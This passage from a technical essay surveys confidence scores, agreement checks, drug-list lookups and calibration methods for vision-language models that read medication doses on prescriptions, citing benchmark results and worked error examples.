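| EgoTextVQA | 0.63 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.644 | 0.738 |
| Average | 0.55 (probe: 0.54) | 0.604 | 0.669 | 0.646 | 0.750 |

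(On OCRBench v2 the baseline is 0.58 if the prompt invites the model to say "I don't know", because that wording changes some of its answers.)

On the driving videos, stated confidence was no better than always abstaining, repeated sampling was one point better, and the probe was ten points better. On HierText, the probe's lead over token probability disappears when each is compared with always abstaining in its own set of runs. The probe gained 15 points over that baseline and token probability gained 16. The baselines differ because the model's accuracy differed between the two sets of runs, for reasons that aren't clear. So the probe's advantage looks solid on OCRBench v2 and the driving videos, but less so elsewhere.

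The ranking also depends on the model. For Gemma3-12B, the same probe averaged 0.727, barely ahead of repeated sampling at 0.714, while token probability scored 0.660 and stated confidence 0.455. On HierText, repeated sampling was the best method for that model.

A pharmacy would care more about performance on documents unlike the training data. Yao and colleagues trained the probe on each benchmark in turn and tested it on the other three. They also set the threshold for repeated sampling on each benchmark and applied it to the other three. Repeated sampling did better than the probe on average in seven of the eight combinations of model and training benchmark. Qwen's probe trained on SEED-Bench-2-Plus scored 0.501 on OCRBench v2, which is worse than always abstaining. The one exception was Qwen's probe trained on OCRBench v2, the largest and most varied of the four benchmarks. This suggests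 that a probe for prescriptions would probably need labelled handwriting from many doctors and clinics.

Yao and colleagues also tested probes trained on HierText with covered text, noise and other artificial sources of doubt, and report an average accuracy of 0.825. This is less impressive than it sounds because a model will get nearly every question about covered text wrong, so always abstaining would presumably also do very well on those questions.

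The most useful layers were often in the middle of the model, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that some middle layers favoured the right token when the output was wrong. But a probe can't recover a decimal point that is missing from the vision encoder's output.

Attention, which shows the parts of the image a model draws on, may be even less informative about misread characters. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a model had to name the letters in simple images, and 61% of its errors were letters that appeared nowhere in the image, most often O for Q. In 98% of those errors, the attention heads that track location were on the correct part of the image, so a system that checked only attention location would have accepted nearly all of them. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, total attention to the image was also a weak signal, averaging 0.573 for Qwen.

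### Five views of the same word

Instead of adding randomness to the output, software can change the image slightly and see whether the reading survives. Gong, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausibility to Verifiability*, turn this idea into a fixed rule called the Geometric Risk Controller. It works with any model, because it needs only the text that comes back. With the default settings, it has five steps:

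1. Read the original image and four copies with small shifts, different crops or changes of scale.
2. Tidy the spacing and, where appropriate, the capitals, then discard any reading too long to fit the visible text.
3. Abstain if fewer than three readings remain.
4. Find the most common reading, $s^*$, and abstain if there is a tie.
5. Accept $s^*$ if at least half of the remaining readings match it and their average distance from it is at most 0.4.

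For $n$ remaining readings $y_k$, the two quantities in the last step are

$$q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\mathbf{1}[y_k = s^*], \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} d(y_k, s^*)$$

where $d$ is the number of edits between two readings divided by the length of the longer one.

Suppose the five views of a strength return "2.5 mg" three times, "25 mg" once and a long run of repeated text once. The length check removes the repeated text. Three of the remaining four readings agree, so $q$ is 0.75. The other is one edit away out of six characters, so $\Delta$ is 0.04, and the system accepts "2.5 mg". If "25 mg" had come back three times and "2.5 mg" once, $q$ and $\Delta$ would have the same values and the system would accept "25 mg". The distance limit is little help with doses because the most dangerous alternatives are often only a character apart. A stricter setting that requires 90% agreement would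 abstain in both cases.

Gong and colleagues tested the rule on printed words cropped from photographs, such as shop signs. The most striking result was for LLaVA-Phi3, a small model, on the IIIT5K test set. They counted extreme errors, where the number of edits is at least twice the length of the true text. Without abstention, the model made 33.7 extreme errors per thousand words. A threshold on average token probability reduced this to 19.6 per thousand accepted words at 90.0% coverage, and the five-view rule reduced it to 0.3 at 89.5% coverage. The five-view rule took 4.5 times as long as a single reading.

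A misread dose would almost never count as an extreme error, because only an output at least twice as long as the true text can reach that level. Reading "0.5 mg" as "5 mg" gives a CER of 33%. The result therefore shows that the rule stops runaway text, which a length check can do largely by itself. On the same test, the length check without the agreement rule cut the mean CER from 110.5% to 11.2%, agreement without the length check cut it to 21.8%, and the two together cut it to 8.4%.

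Altered views also helped much less with a better reader. For GLM-OCR, the mean CER among accepted words was 4.0% with five views and 4.4% with the token-probability threshold, at about the same coverage. That small difference is probably a better guide than the extreme errors to how much altered views would help with reading doses.

A close crop of the strength might help more than a small shift of the image. The shift leaves a faint decimal point about the same size, but enlarging the crop before the model reads it spreads the point over more visual tokens. If the model reads different doses from the close-up and the full page, the close-up may contain evidence that the first reading lacked. Cropping can also go wrong. *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* traced much of the reader's failure on handwriting to a faulty cropping step. Better crops, a larger model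 and a new check on the numbers together raised the number of handwritten medications the reader recovered from 0 to 20 of 45.

### When every reading is wrong in the same way

Suppose a doctor prescribes haloperidol, an antipsychotic, at 0.5 mg. The zero is small, the decimal point is faint, and the model reads "5 mg". The software takes four more readings, and all of them are "5 mg".

| Signal | Result |
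|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 5 of 5, a score of 1 |
| Spread of the answers | None |
| Five-view rule, strictest setting | $q = 1$, $\Delta = 0$, accept |

The system would record ten times the intended dose with the highest possible confidence. If the same cause produces the misreading each time, a higher threshold or 50 more readings would not catch the error.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 doses for a pharmacy and misreads 60. Forty of the misreadings change from one run to the next, and 20 are the same every time. Of the 940 correct readings, 900 are unanimous. Accepting only unanimous readings gives 92% coverage and reduces the error rate from 6% to 2.2%. But the 20 remaining errors all have perfect agreement, so no agreement threshold can remove them without rejecting everything.

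Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, prove a general version of this for charts. Let $a$ be the true value and let $e$ be the model's consistent error, so that it reports $e(a)$. Here $e$ multiplies by ten. Restyling the chart leaves the true value alone, so the model reports $e(a)$ again and the two readings agree however wrong they are. The only way to expose the error is to change the true value in a known way, $\varphi$, and check whether the reading changes to match. The error stays hidden exactly when

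$$e(\varphi(a)) = \varphi(e(a))$$

The model read a 0.5 mg haloperidol dose as 5 mg. If we could double the dose on the page to 1 mg, the model would read 10 mg, which is double its first answer, so the error would stay hidden. If we could instead add 1 mg to the original dose, the model would read the resulting 1.5 mg as 15 mg. Its first answer implies 6 mg, so the mismatch would expose the error. Khanbayov and Kurban prove that one multiplication and one addition together are enough to expose any error that scales or shifts a number consistently.

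This test was possible because a program drew the charts and could redraw them with new data. Of 900 answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 97 were wrong but stayed mostly the same when the chart's style changed. At a threshold that would also flag 14% of correct answers, token probability caught 26% of these stable errors. Repeated sampling caught 23% of the 39 in a smaller sample. Changing the data caught 54%. But nobody can easily redraw a doctor's handwriting with a different dose. Covering the dose, as in the experiment suggested earlier, could expose a number that came from the language prior, but it would not catch a model that saw the 5 and missed the decimal point.

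Agreement can also be misleading on a large scale. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed graduate-level science questions that models had answered 50 times each. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. The 48% doesn't apply to doses, because these were hard text questions with four options, and a preference for certain option positions explained some of the agreement. But the comparison shows that one model can be more consistent than another without being more accurate, so anyone who upgrades the model should measure its agreement score again.

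### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second model might read the point that the first one missed. *Consensus Entropy* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds a score on this idea. Each model reads the same image, and the similarity between each pair of readings is one minus the distance $d$ from the five-view rule. The method computes these similarities for progressively longer parts of the text, turns them into a distribution and takes its entropy. A low value is meant to indicate agreement. The entropy formula can't work quite as printed, though, because three identical readings have equal similarities, which give the highest possible entropy, 1.10. The paper's own example with one different reading gives 1.09. The version the paper recommends averages how far each reading is from the others, which does rise with disagreement. Comparing two readings takes well under a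 millisecond, so nearly all the added computing time comes from running the extra models.

The most relevant test used 1,000 pages from books, papers and teaching materials. Qwen2.5-VL-72B transcribed them and people graded the transcriptions. A second model then helped predict each grade, either by acting as a judge and scoring the transcription against the page, or by transcribing the page itself so that software could compare the two versions. The table gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, for each grade.

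| Human grade | GPT-4o as judge | Agreement with GPT-4o | Qwen2-VL-7B as judge | Agreement with Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect (0.9–1.0) | 72.1 | 57.3 | 70.1 | 70.9 |
| Minor errors (0.7–0.8) | 18.4 | 40.2 | 19.8 | 39.6 |
| Partly correct (0.4–0.6) | 21.5 | 38.7 | 0.0 | 27.3 |
| Mostly wrong (0.0–0.3) | 48.2 | 65.4 | 54.7 | 67.4 |
| Overall | 40.0 | 48.0 | 36.1 | 51.3 |

Transcribing the page again worked better overall than judging it, scoring 51.3 against 36.1 with the small Qwen model. But on near-perfect pages, agreement with GPT-4o did much worse than GPT-4o's own judgement. Differences in format may explain this. In another test, other models answered "11.90" while GPT-4o gave the same amount in a full sentence, which counted as disagreement. After Zhang and colleagues cleaned up GPT-4o's answers, accuracy among the answers with the strongest agreement rose from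 84% to 93%.

Grades for whole pages are also too coarse for prescriptions, because a missing decimal point barely changes the grade. Software should compare the models' readings field by field, after converting units and ignoring spaces.

How much a second model helps depends on how often it makes the same mistake. The share of doses on which both models agree on the same wrong answer is

$$P(A\text{ wrong}) \times P(B\text{ wrong} \mid A\text{ wrong}) \times P(\text{same answer} \mid \text{both wrong})$$

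Suppose two models each misread 5% of doses, and when both are wrong they give the same answer 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, they give the same wrong answer on 1.5 of every 1,000 doses. If model B instead misreads 40% of the doses that model A misreads, the rate is 12 per 1,000.

Evidence from text questions suggests that different models' errors are not independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models and found that when both were wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. The rate was slightly higher for models from the same company and for more accurate models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one of the 15 was right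 on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

These tests used questions with an attractive wrong answer, and transcription may be different because there are many more ways to misread a word. *Combining Synthetic and Real Data for Low-Resource Historical OCR* (2026) tested three recognisers on 753 images of historical Manchu words, and they made 28, 32 and 34 errors. If the errors were independent, there would be about a 5% chance that all three misread even one of the same images, but all three gave the same wrong transcription for six. Agreement was still useful. The recognisers agreed on 686 images, and accepting only those would give a coverage of 91% and a selective risk of 0.9%, compared with an error rate of 3.7% for the best recogniser alone.

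Readers sometimes make the same mistake because the ink looks more like the wrong dose, which is probably why 10 of the 15 clinicians tested by Brits and colleagues read 750 mg as 250 mg. Models may also share a language prior, because they learn from much of the same text. In *WildHandBench* (2026), a benchmark of handwriting, 52% to 84% of text errors, depending on the model, were fluent text that came from the prior rather than confusion between similar characters. Compact models built for reading text made relatively more visual errors, so pairing one with a large general model might give more independent mistakes than pairing two large models. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gain could be small, since checking Qwen2.5-VL-72B against models from other families gave an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.918 against other Qwen models.

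Researchers could measure this on prescriptions with little new work because the repeated runs by Somil and colleagues give up to 12 readings of every field. They could count the fields where all 12 readings give the same wrong value, which would show how many repeated misreadings pass even the strictest agreement rule.

### Drug lists as a check and as a hint

The five signals so far depend on a model's output or internal states. A drug list provides separate evidence. Software takes the name, form and strength from the record, converts the units and looks for that combination among real products. "Warfarin tablet, 25 mg" fails because warfarin tablets don't come in that strength, even if five models all read it that way. The check applies only to the product's strength. A dose may be several tablets, so checking it requires a separate list of safe dose ranges.

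The same check would miss the haloperidol error, since manufacturers sell both 0.5 mg and 5 mg tablets. A list can rule out impossible readings but can't confirm that a possible one is right. It can also reject a correct reading if the product is missing from the list, perhaps because it is new or local.

A fixed check can still stop many bad records. In *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, a final rule-based check reduced unsafe outputs from 45 to 1 without removing a correct medication. But the system was recovering only 8% of medications at the time, so there were few correct ones the check could have removed. Testing it with a more accurate reader would better show how often it removes correct medications.

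Some systems also show the list to the model before or while it reads, which is much riskier. In RxLens, Jagatap and colleagues give the model catalogue entries that resemble each line of the machine-read text. On handwritten prescriptions, this raised the share of medicine names recovered from 47% to 57%, but the share with the right name, form and strength rose only from 15% to 18%. On printed prescriptions, the latter share fell from 33% to 31%. The catalogue therefore helped mainly with names, but a wrong strength can be just as dangerous as a wrong name.

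Jagatap and colleagues give the example of "Dislar", which the system corrected to "Deslor", a name that differs by two of its six letters. A pharmacist would want this correction if the text recogniser had misread the name. But if a doctor had written the name of a real product called Dislar that wasn't in the catalogue, the same process could change it to Deslor, and the patient could get the wrong drug. This is because the catalogue makes only its own entries more likely. Jagatap and colleagues say that performance depends heavily on how complete the catalogue is.

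The full system ranks possible products for a customer and a pharmacist to review. For handwritten prescriptions, the top suggestion was right for 38.4% of medicines, and the right product was among the top three for 53.9%, so reviewers need to reject all three suggestions for nearly half of the medicines. The system took about 12 seconds and cost 2.3 cents per prescription, compared with 4 seconds and 1.7 cents for a simpler version that found the right product less often.

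A list that has influenced the reading can't serve as an independent check on it, because any name taken from the list will pass a search of that list, even if it is the wrong drug. It is safer to have the model read the prescription without the list, save that reading, and then look it up. If "warfarin 25 mg" fails the lookup, the software should leave the strength blank and send the line to a person. Having the model retry until the record passes could produce "warfarin 2.5 mg", but it could also produce a different drug that does come in 25 mg tablets, much as ciprofloxacin became gliclazide.

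## Experiments in turning scores into probabilities

Kumar's invoice classifier ranked errors well, but its scores were unreliable as probabilities until a calibration step corrected them. Calibration requires fields with known answers. If a pharmacy checks 700 strength fields with raw scores above 0.95 and finds 644 of them right, the calibrated value for such a field is 644/700, or 0.92. If the raw scores were accurate probabilities, we would expect fewer than 35 errors in the 700 fields, but there are 56.

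The 0.92 estimate is based on 700 fields and has a 95% interval of about 0.90 to 0.94. The estimate applies only to this model reading strengths on prescriptions like these.

### Four ways to fit the correction

The calculation above is an example of binning. It sorts the labelled fields into bins by raw score, and every later field in bin $B_m$ gets the share of labelled fields there that were right:

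$$\hat s = \frac{1}{|B_m|}\sum_{i \in B_m} z_i$$

Isotonic regression finds the best-fitting step function $f$ that never falls as the raw score rises:

$$\min_f \sum_i \bigl(z_i - f(s_i)\bigr)^2 \quad \text{with } f(s) \le f(s') \text{ whenever } s \le s'$$

If a group of fields turns out less accurate than the group scoring just below it, isotonic regression merges the two. It starts from individual scores, but the merging is easier to see with bins. Here are 1,000 made-up strengths:

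| Raw score | Fields | Right | Binning | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 700 | 644 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.90–0.95 | 80 | 52 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 0.80–0.90 | 120 | 84 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Below 0.80 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Logistic scaling, also known as Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve with a slope $a$ and a shift $b$:

$$\hat s = \sigma\bigl(a\,\mathrm{logit}(s) + b\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

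The fit picks the $a$ and $b$ that make the known labels most likely, by minimising

$$-\sum_i \bigl[z_i \ln \hat s_i + (1-z_i)\ln(1-\hat s_i)\bigr]$$

Temperature scaling has a single parameter, $T$. It divides the logits $x_k$, the raw numbers a model computes for each possible token, before they become probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{x_j/T}}$$

For a single score, temperature scaling is the same as Platt scaling with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. A temperature of 1.6 turns 0.98 into 0.92 and 0.85 into 0.75. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature, so temperature scaling can't lower an overconfident score from above 0.5 to below it.

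*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) gives an extreme example. MedGemma-27B, a medical vision-language model, was right on about 40% of images of colorectal tissue but nearly always stated a confidence of 90% or more. The fitted temperature of 200 pushed almost every score to about 0.5, which reduced ECE from 0.553 to 0.106, roughly the gap between 0.5 and the model's accuracy of 0.4. Platt scaling, which can also shift the scores, reduced ECE to 0.010, but the Brier score was 0.240, the same as for using the average accuracy as the confidence for every image. The stated confidence contained almost no information about which answers were right, and calibration couldn't add any.

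Isotonic regression can fit calibration curves that a single temperature can't. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematics questions, it often reduced ECE the most. This flexibility is risky when there are few labels. If the 30 highest-scoring strengths are all read correctly, isotonic regression gives them a score of 1.00. But if 8% of such strengths were misread, 30 correct readings in a row would still occur about 8% of the time.

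### When calibration changes the ranking

Platt scaling with a positive slope doesn't change the ranking of fields, and neither does temperature scaling applied to each field's score. A negative slope would reverse the ranking, but the fitted slope was positive for all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). Isotonic regression can create ties but never puts a lower-scoring field ahead of a higher-scoring one. Binning can change the order. In the table, it moves the fields scoring 0.80–0.90 ahead of those scoring 0.90–0.95, though with so few fields, that reversal could easily be chance.

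Temperatures applied to tokens are an exception because they can change the ranking. Suppose one digit has a probability of 0.60 and 40 other tokens have 0.01 each, while a second digit has 0.55 and a single rival has 0.45. At a temperature of 2, the first digit drops to 0.16 and the second only to 0.53, so the second now ranks higher. This change may well be harmful, since a single strong rival is often more worrying than many weak ones.

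Drug names and doses need separate curves, and using them can also change the ranking. Suppose the pharmacy also has 700 drug names with raw scores above 0.95, of which 686 are right. One curve for both types would give all 1,400 fields a value of 0.95, and a threshold of 0.95 would accept them all. Separate curves give the names 0.98 and the strengths 0.92, so the same threshold accepts the names and sends the strengths to a person. The ranking improves because separate curves use the type of field as well as the raw score.

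The drawback is that every type needs its own labels, and a pharmacy may have only a few dozen for an error-prone type such as "as needed" instructions. One compromise is to fit a Platt curve with the same slope for all types and a separate shift for each.

### Error prediction and temperature scaling for handwriting

In *Confidence Prediction for Lexicon-Free OCR*, Mor and Wolf (2018) tested confidence scores on handwritten words and on a million examples of dollar amounts from the document-processing company Orbograph. The amounts came from printed documents and, occasionally, handwritten ones.

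Their text recogniser gives each possible reading a probability. On IAM, a collection of handwritten English words, the probability of the top reading had an AUROC of 0.493, no better than a coin toss. One reason is that this probability tends to fall as the image gets wider. They did much better by comparing the two most likely readings, with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$\text{confidence} = 1 - \frac{p_2}{p_1}$$

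This score had an AUROC of 0.913, but it isn't the probability that the reading is right. If the recogniser gives its best reading a probability $p_1$ of only 0.30 and $p_2$ is 0.03, the score is still 0.90.

They also trained a second network to predict errors from the recogniser's internal activations. It reached only 0.793 on IAM, where training data was scarce. On dollar amounts, when the test included faulty images that the system should reject, it reached 0.998, compared with 0.987 for the ratio. Almost all of its highest scores went to "$0.00", a very common amount. An error predictor for prescriptions might likewise give a high score to "500 mg" because it is common, even when the ink is unclear.

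For the handwriting tests, Mor and Wolf trained the error predictor on data that the recogniser had not been trained on. A recogniser that has memorised its training images makes no errors on them, so a predictor trained on the same images would learn that the recogniser is always right. A calibration curve needs separate data for the same reason. The labelled data must also include fields the system would accept without review. If a pharmacy labels only the fields it sends for review, it learns nothing about errors in the high-scoring fields.

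Temperature scaling made the confidence scores of PyLaia, an open-source recogniser for lines of text, correlate more closely with its accuracy. Most of the raw scores fell between 0.97 and 0.99. Tarride, Schneider and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Automatic Text Recognition with Language Models in the PyLaia Open-Source Library*, tried temperatures from 1 to 6 on 12 collections, 11 of them handwritten. The best temperature ranged from 1.5 to 4.0 and raised the linear correlation between a line's score and the recognition rate (one minus the CER) on all 12. It rose from 0.45 to 0.56 on modern French letters and from 0.23 to 0.71 on old marriage records by a single writer.

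A score can correlate perfectly with accuracy and still be miscalibrated, for example if it is always ten points too high. Like the CER, the recognition rate gives little information about doses. Tarride and colleagues write that temperature scaling leaves the rank correlation unchanged, but they don't report testing this. As the two-digit example shows, this doesn't necessarily hold for line scores, which average over many characters.

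### What changes with a generative model

These two recognisers estimate which character appears at each position across the image. A vision-language model also relies heavily on the text it has already written, which makes its errors more plausible. *Perception and Semantic Aware Regularization for Sequential Confidence Calibration* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared a recogniser that relied mainly on shape with others that used context, testing them on text in photographs. When the shape-based recogniser misread a zero, it wrote the letter "o" 96% of the time. The others generally made more plausible errors, and the more plausible a wrong reading was, the more overconfident the recogniser tended to be.

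A check that strengths contain only digits would catch the letter "o", but it wouldn't catch a 25 in place of 2.5.

With a generative model, calibrating the finished field also makes more sense than calibrating the tokens. The same method then works with any score, including stated confidence and agreement. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) makes a similar choice, using temperature scaling for image classifiers and Platt scaling for generated text. The labelled fields used for calibration must include medicines the model invented, marked as wrong.

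The calibration temperature changes only the score for a dose the model has already written. It is separate from the temperature setting that controls how random the model's output is, and changing that setting can change the dose itself.

### Model size, prompts and fitted curves

The three most detailed experiments in this section asked models about medical images instead of handwriting. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, April 2026) tested eight open models on three collections of radiology questions. It measured confidence by sampling 20 answers to each question and checking how much they agreed.

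| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 56.2% | 86.0% | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 60.5% | 94.3% | 0.340 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 65.1% | 95.4% | 0.307 |
| InternVL3 2B | 55.4% | 77.4% | 0.227 |
| InternVL3 8B | 61.8% | 81.1% | 0.204 |
| InternVL3 38B | 54.9% | 76.7% | 0.231 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 43.4% | 64.0% | 0.213 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 47.2% | 75.1% | 0.285 |

All eight were overconfident, and larger models were no better calibrated. In 15 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, the larger one was better calibrated in 8 and worse in 7.

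No type of prompt helped consistently either. On open questions, where the model writes its own answer, the ECE of stated confidence averaged 0.419 for the 7B and 8B models. Asking for several candidate answers reduced it only to 0.356. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.042 and isotonic regression to 0.035. On closed questions, such as yes-or-no ones, Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.243 to 0.038.

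Platt scaling didn't change AUROC. For InternVL3-8B's stated confidence on open questions, AUROC was 0.614 before and after scaling. On the closed questions from one collection, Qwen3-VL-32B's agreement scores had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 in every test split, so they were no better than chance at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Platt scaling still reduced their ECE from 0.296 to 0.022.

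About 100 to 200 labels were usually enough for calibration, and 10 to 25 gave most of the benefit. But these models got 35–57% of the questions wrong, so 200 labeled answers included about 70 to 113 errors. A model that misreads 8% of medication strengths would make only 16 errors in 200 fields, and a pharmacy would need to label nearly 900 fields to find 70. Certifying a very low error rate takes even more labeled fields.

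### Adding a sign of hallucination

To improve the ranking, Byun and colleagues added a second signal. The model answers each question ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered one, and a formula turns the two sets of answers into a hallucination score $h$. A higher $h$ means the answer is less likely to come from the image. With $c$ as the original confidence, the calibrated value is

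$$\hat s = \sigma(a\,c + b\,h + d)$$

For Qwen3-VL-8B's stated confidence on open questions, the average fitted values were $a = 12.9$, $b = -0.79$ and $d = -11.3$. With these values, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.72 if $h$ is 0 and 0.54 if $h$ is 1. A confidence of 0.90 with $h$ at 0 becomes 0.58, so that answer ranks above the 0.95 answer with the worse hallucination score. An ordinary Platt curve with a positive slope would keep the two answers in their original order.

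Across all eight models, the method raised AUROC by 5.3 points on average, and by 10.1 points for stated confidence on open questions. In that setting, InternVL3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.614 to 0.742. The gains on closed questions were small and inconsistent, and the gap between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" was a better second signal there, raising Qwen3-VL-8B's AUROC from 0.551 to 0.789.

Reading a prescription is closer to an open question, so the larger gains might apply to it too. But the method needs 20 extra answers per question, and it probably wouldn't catch the error if the model missed a decimal point in both versions of the image.

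### Training a model to state better confidence

In *Just how sure are you?* (June 2026), Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues trained MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 4,000 multiple-choice questions from the OmniMedVQA collection. Each question came in four versions, which combined either the real image or a black one with either the original wrong options or substitutes from other questions. The model answered each version ten times, and its share of right answers, $\hat a$, was the training target for its stated confidence.

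If $p(v)$ is the probability that the model writes confidence $v$ on a scale from 0 to $N$, the first two parts of the training loss are

$$L_{\text{Brier}} = \sum_v p(v)\left(\hat a - \frac{v}{N}\right)^2, \qquad L_{\text{anchor}} = \sum_v p(v)\left(\frac{v}{N} - 0.5\right)^2$$

The full loss is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{Brier}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{anchor}} + \alpha L_{\text{align}} + \beta L_{\text{KL}}$$

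The third part makes confidence fall as much as accuracy does between versions, for instance when the image turns black. The fourth keeps the model's answers close to the original ones.

On their own, the first two parts push confidence towards $\lambda \hat a + (1-\lambda) \times 0.5$. For MedGemma, $\lambda$ was 0.2, so the target for a question it always gets right would be 0.6. The third part partly offsets this pull towards 0.5, but the pull may explain why MedGemma's calibration got worse on OmniMedVQA, where it was most accurate. The table shows results before and after training.

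| Model | Test questions | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | OmniMedVQA (same source as training) | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.628 → 0.926 |
| MedGemma-4B | PMC-VQA | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.533 → 0.640 |
| MedGemma-4B | MedXpertQA | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.486 → 0.514 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | OmniMedVQA (same source as training) | 0.381 → 0.136 | 0.567 → 0.884 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | PMC-VQA | 0.504 → 0.058 | 0.517 → 0.703 |
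| Qwen2-VL-7B | MedXpertQA | 0.790 → 0.314 | 0.501 → 0.487 |

The ranking improved much more on new questions from the training source than on other collections, where the gain was modest or absent. However, MedGemma's accuracy on the new questions also rose by ten points, so the two AUROCs were computed on different sets of answers. MedGemma's Brier score on PMC-VQA was 0.243, barely better than the 0.249 it would have got by always reporting its average accuracy as its confidence. On MedXpertQA it was 0.257, clearly worse than the 0.179 it would have got the same way.

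Senoglu and colleagues didn't compare their method with Platt scaling, which might have reduced ECE just as much with far less work. But Platt scaling couldn't have improved the ranking.

For prescriptions, covering the dose would serve the same purpose as the black image. It might teach the model to be less confident when the ink is missing, much as He and colleagues taught a model to leave unreadable characters blank.

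### Separating capability from confidence

In *Separating Capability from Confidence* (September 2026), Xie, Hao and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL-2B to answer questions from SLAKE, a radiology collection, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Accuracy rose from 44% to 64%, but after one training run the model stated 100% confidence on 1,060 of 1,061 test questions.

They then froze the model and trained small classifiers on its internal states, a method they call DualRead. One classifier uses the state just before the answer begins and estimates whether the model can answer the question. The other uses the state after the answer, together with the parts of the image most similar to it. With $\ell$ for each classifier's logit, the combined confidence is

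$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ell_{\text{before}}}{T_{\text{before}}} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\ell_{\text{after}}}{T_{\text{after}}}\right)$$

Both temperatures were fitted on SLAKE and not adjusted for the six other medical collections, so the results directly test whether calibration holds on new data. The table compares DualRead with the stated confidence of the same trained Qwen model.

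| Test questions | Stated confidence: ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC | DualRead: ECE | DualRead: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 0.359 | 0.535 | 0.031 | 0.952 |
| Six other collections, average | 0.472 | 0.507 | 0.217 | 0.666 |

DualRead's results on SLAKE are excellent. On the other collections, it still beat stated confidence, but its average Brier score was 0.267, worse than the roughly 0.226 obtained by always predicting the model's accuracy on each collection. For MedGemma 1.5 (4 billion parameters), AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.647. On one of the six collections, MedGemma's ECE was higher with DualRead (0.376) than with stated confidence (0.234).

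Performance fell most on open questions, where Qwen's AUROC dropped from 0.973 on SLAKE to 0.554 on VQA-RAD, another radiology collection. Qwen answered only 16% of VQA-RAD's open questions correctly. A simpler probe that uses one middle layer ranked answers better than DualRead on the other collections, with an average AUROC of 0.697 for Qwen. Yao and colleagues also found that probes on internal states did much worse on unfamiliar data, so a probe used on prescriptions could easily have the same problem at a new clinic.

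### How a new clinic, language or model version undoes calibration

Calibration can fail when the mix of handwriting changes, even if the model reads each kind as well as before. Suppose 600 of the 700 strengths at the start were in clear handwriting, and the model read 97% of them correctly. The other 100 were in hurried handwriting, and it read 62% of those correctly. That gives 582 + 62 = 644 right, or 92%. A new clinic then sends 400 clear and 300 hurried strengths with the same raw scores. The model reads 388 + 186 = 574 of them correctly, or 82%, but the old curve still gives each one a probability of 0.92.

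A new language can change more than the mix, because it brings unfamiliar abbreviations, drug names and ways of writing numbers. Documents in the same language can also differ. PyLaia's best temperatures on three French collections were 2.0, 2.5 and 4.0, although each collection had its own trained model.

A new model version can change both the errors and the scores. In an extreme case, the Qwen model trained by Xie and colleagues gave nearly all its answers a score of 100%, so no curve could separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Even a new prompt can shift stated confidence enough to require a new curve.

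More encouragingly, Byun and colleagues fitted their hallucination-aware method on each of their three collections and tested it on the other two, and the choice of fitting collection made relatively little difference. But all three contain radiology questions, and the method fits only three numbers, so it was less likely to overfit to one collection.

A pharmacy could detect a large change by checking just 200 more strengths from the high-scoring group. If the probability of a correct reading is still 0.92, about 16 should be wrong, and more than 24 errors would be a clear warning. At the new clinic in the example, there would be about 36. A drop from 0.92 to 0.90 would add only four errors, too few to distinguish from chance. Fitting a new curve fixes the problem if the scores still rank errors well, but otherwise the system needs a better signal.

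### The smallest useful test on handwriting

The 2018 and 2024 experiments showed that scores can rank errors in handwritten words and that a temperature can make line scores follow accuracy more closely. Neither measured whether handwritten fields with a score of 0.9 were right 90% of the time. The 2026 studies measured calibration properly, but for answers about medical images.

A small experiment could do this for prescriptions with one fixed model, one confidence score and one type of field. It would need three sets of 500 handwritten strengths:

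1. Strengths from one clinic, used to fit a Platt curve.
2. Strengths from other prescribers at the same clinic, used to test the curve.
3. Strengths from a different clinic, used to test the same curve without refitting it.

At about three medicines per page, that is roughly 500 prescriptions in total. No prescriber should appear in more than one set, or the test would partly measure how well the curve fits familiar handwriting.

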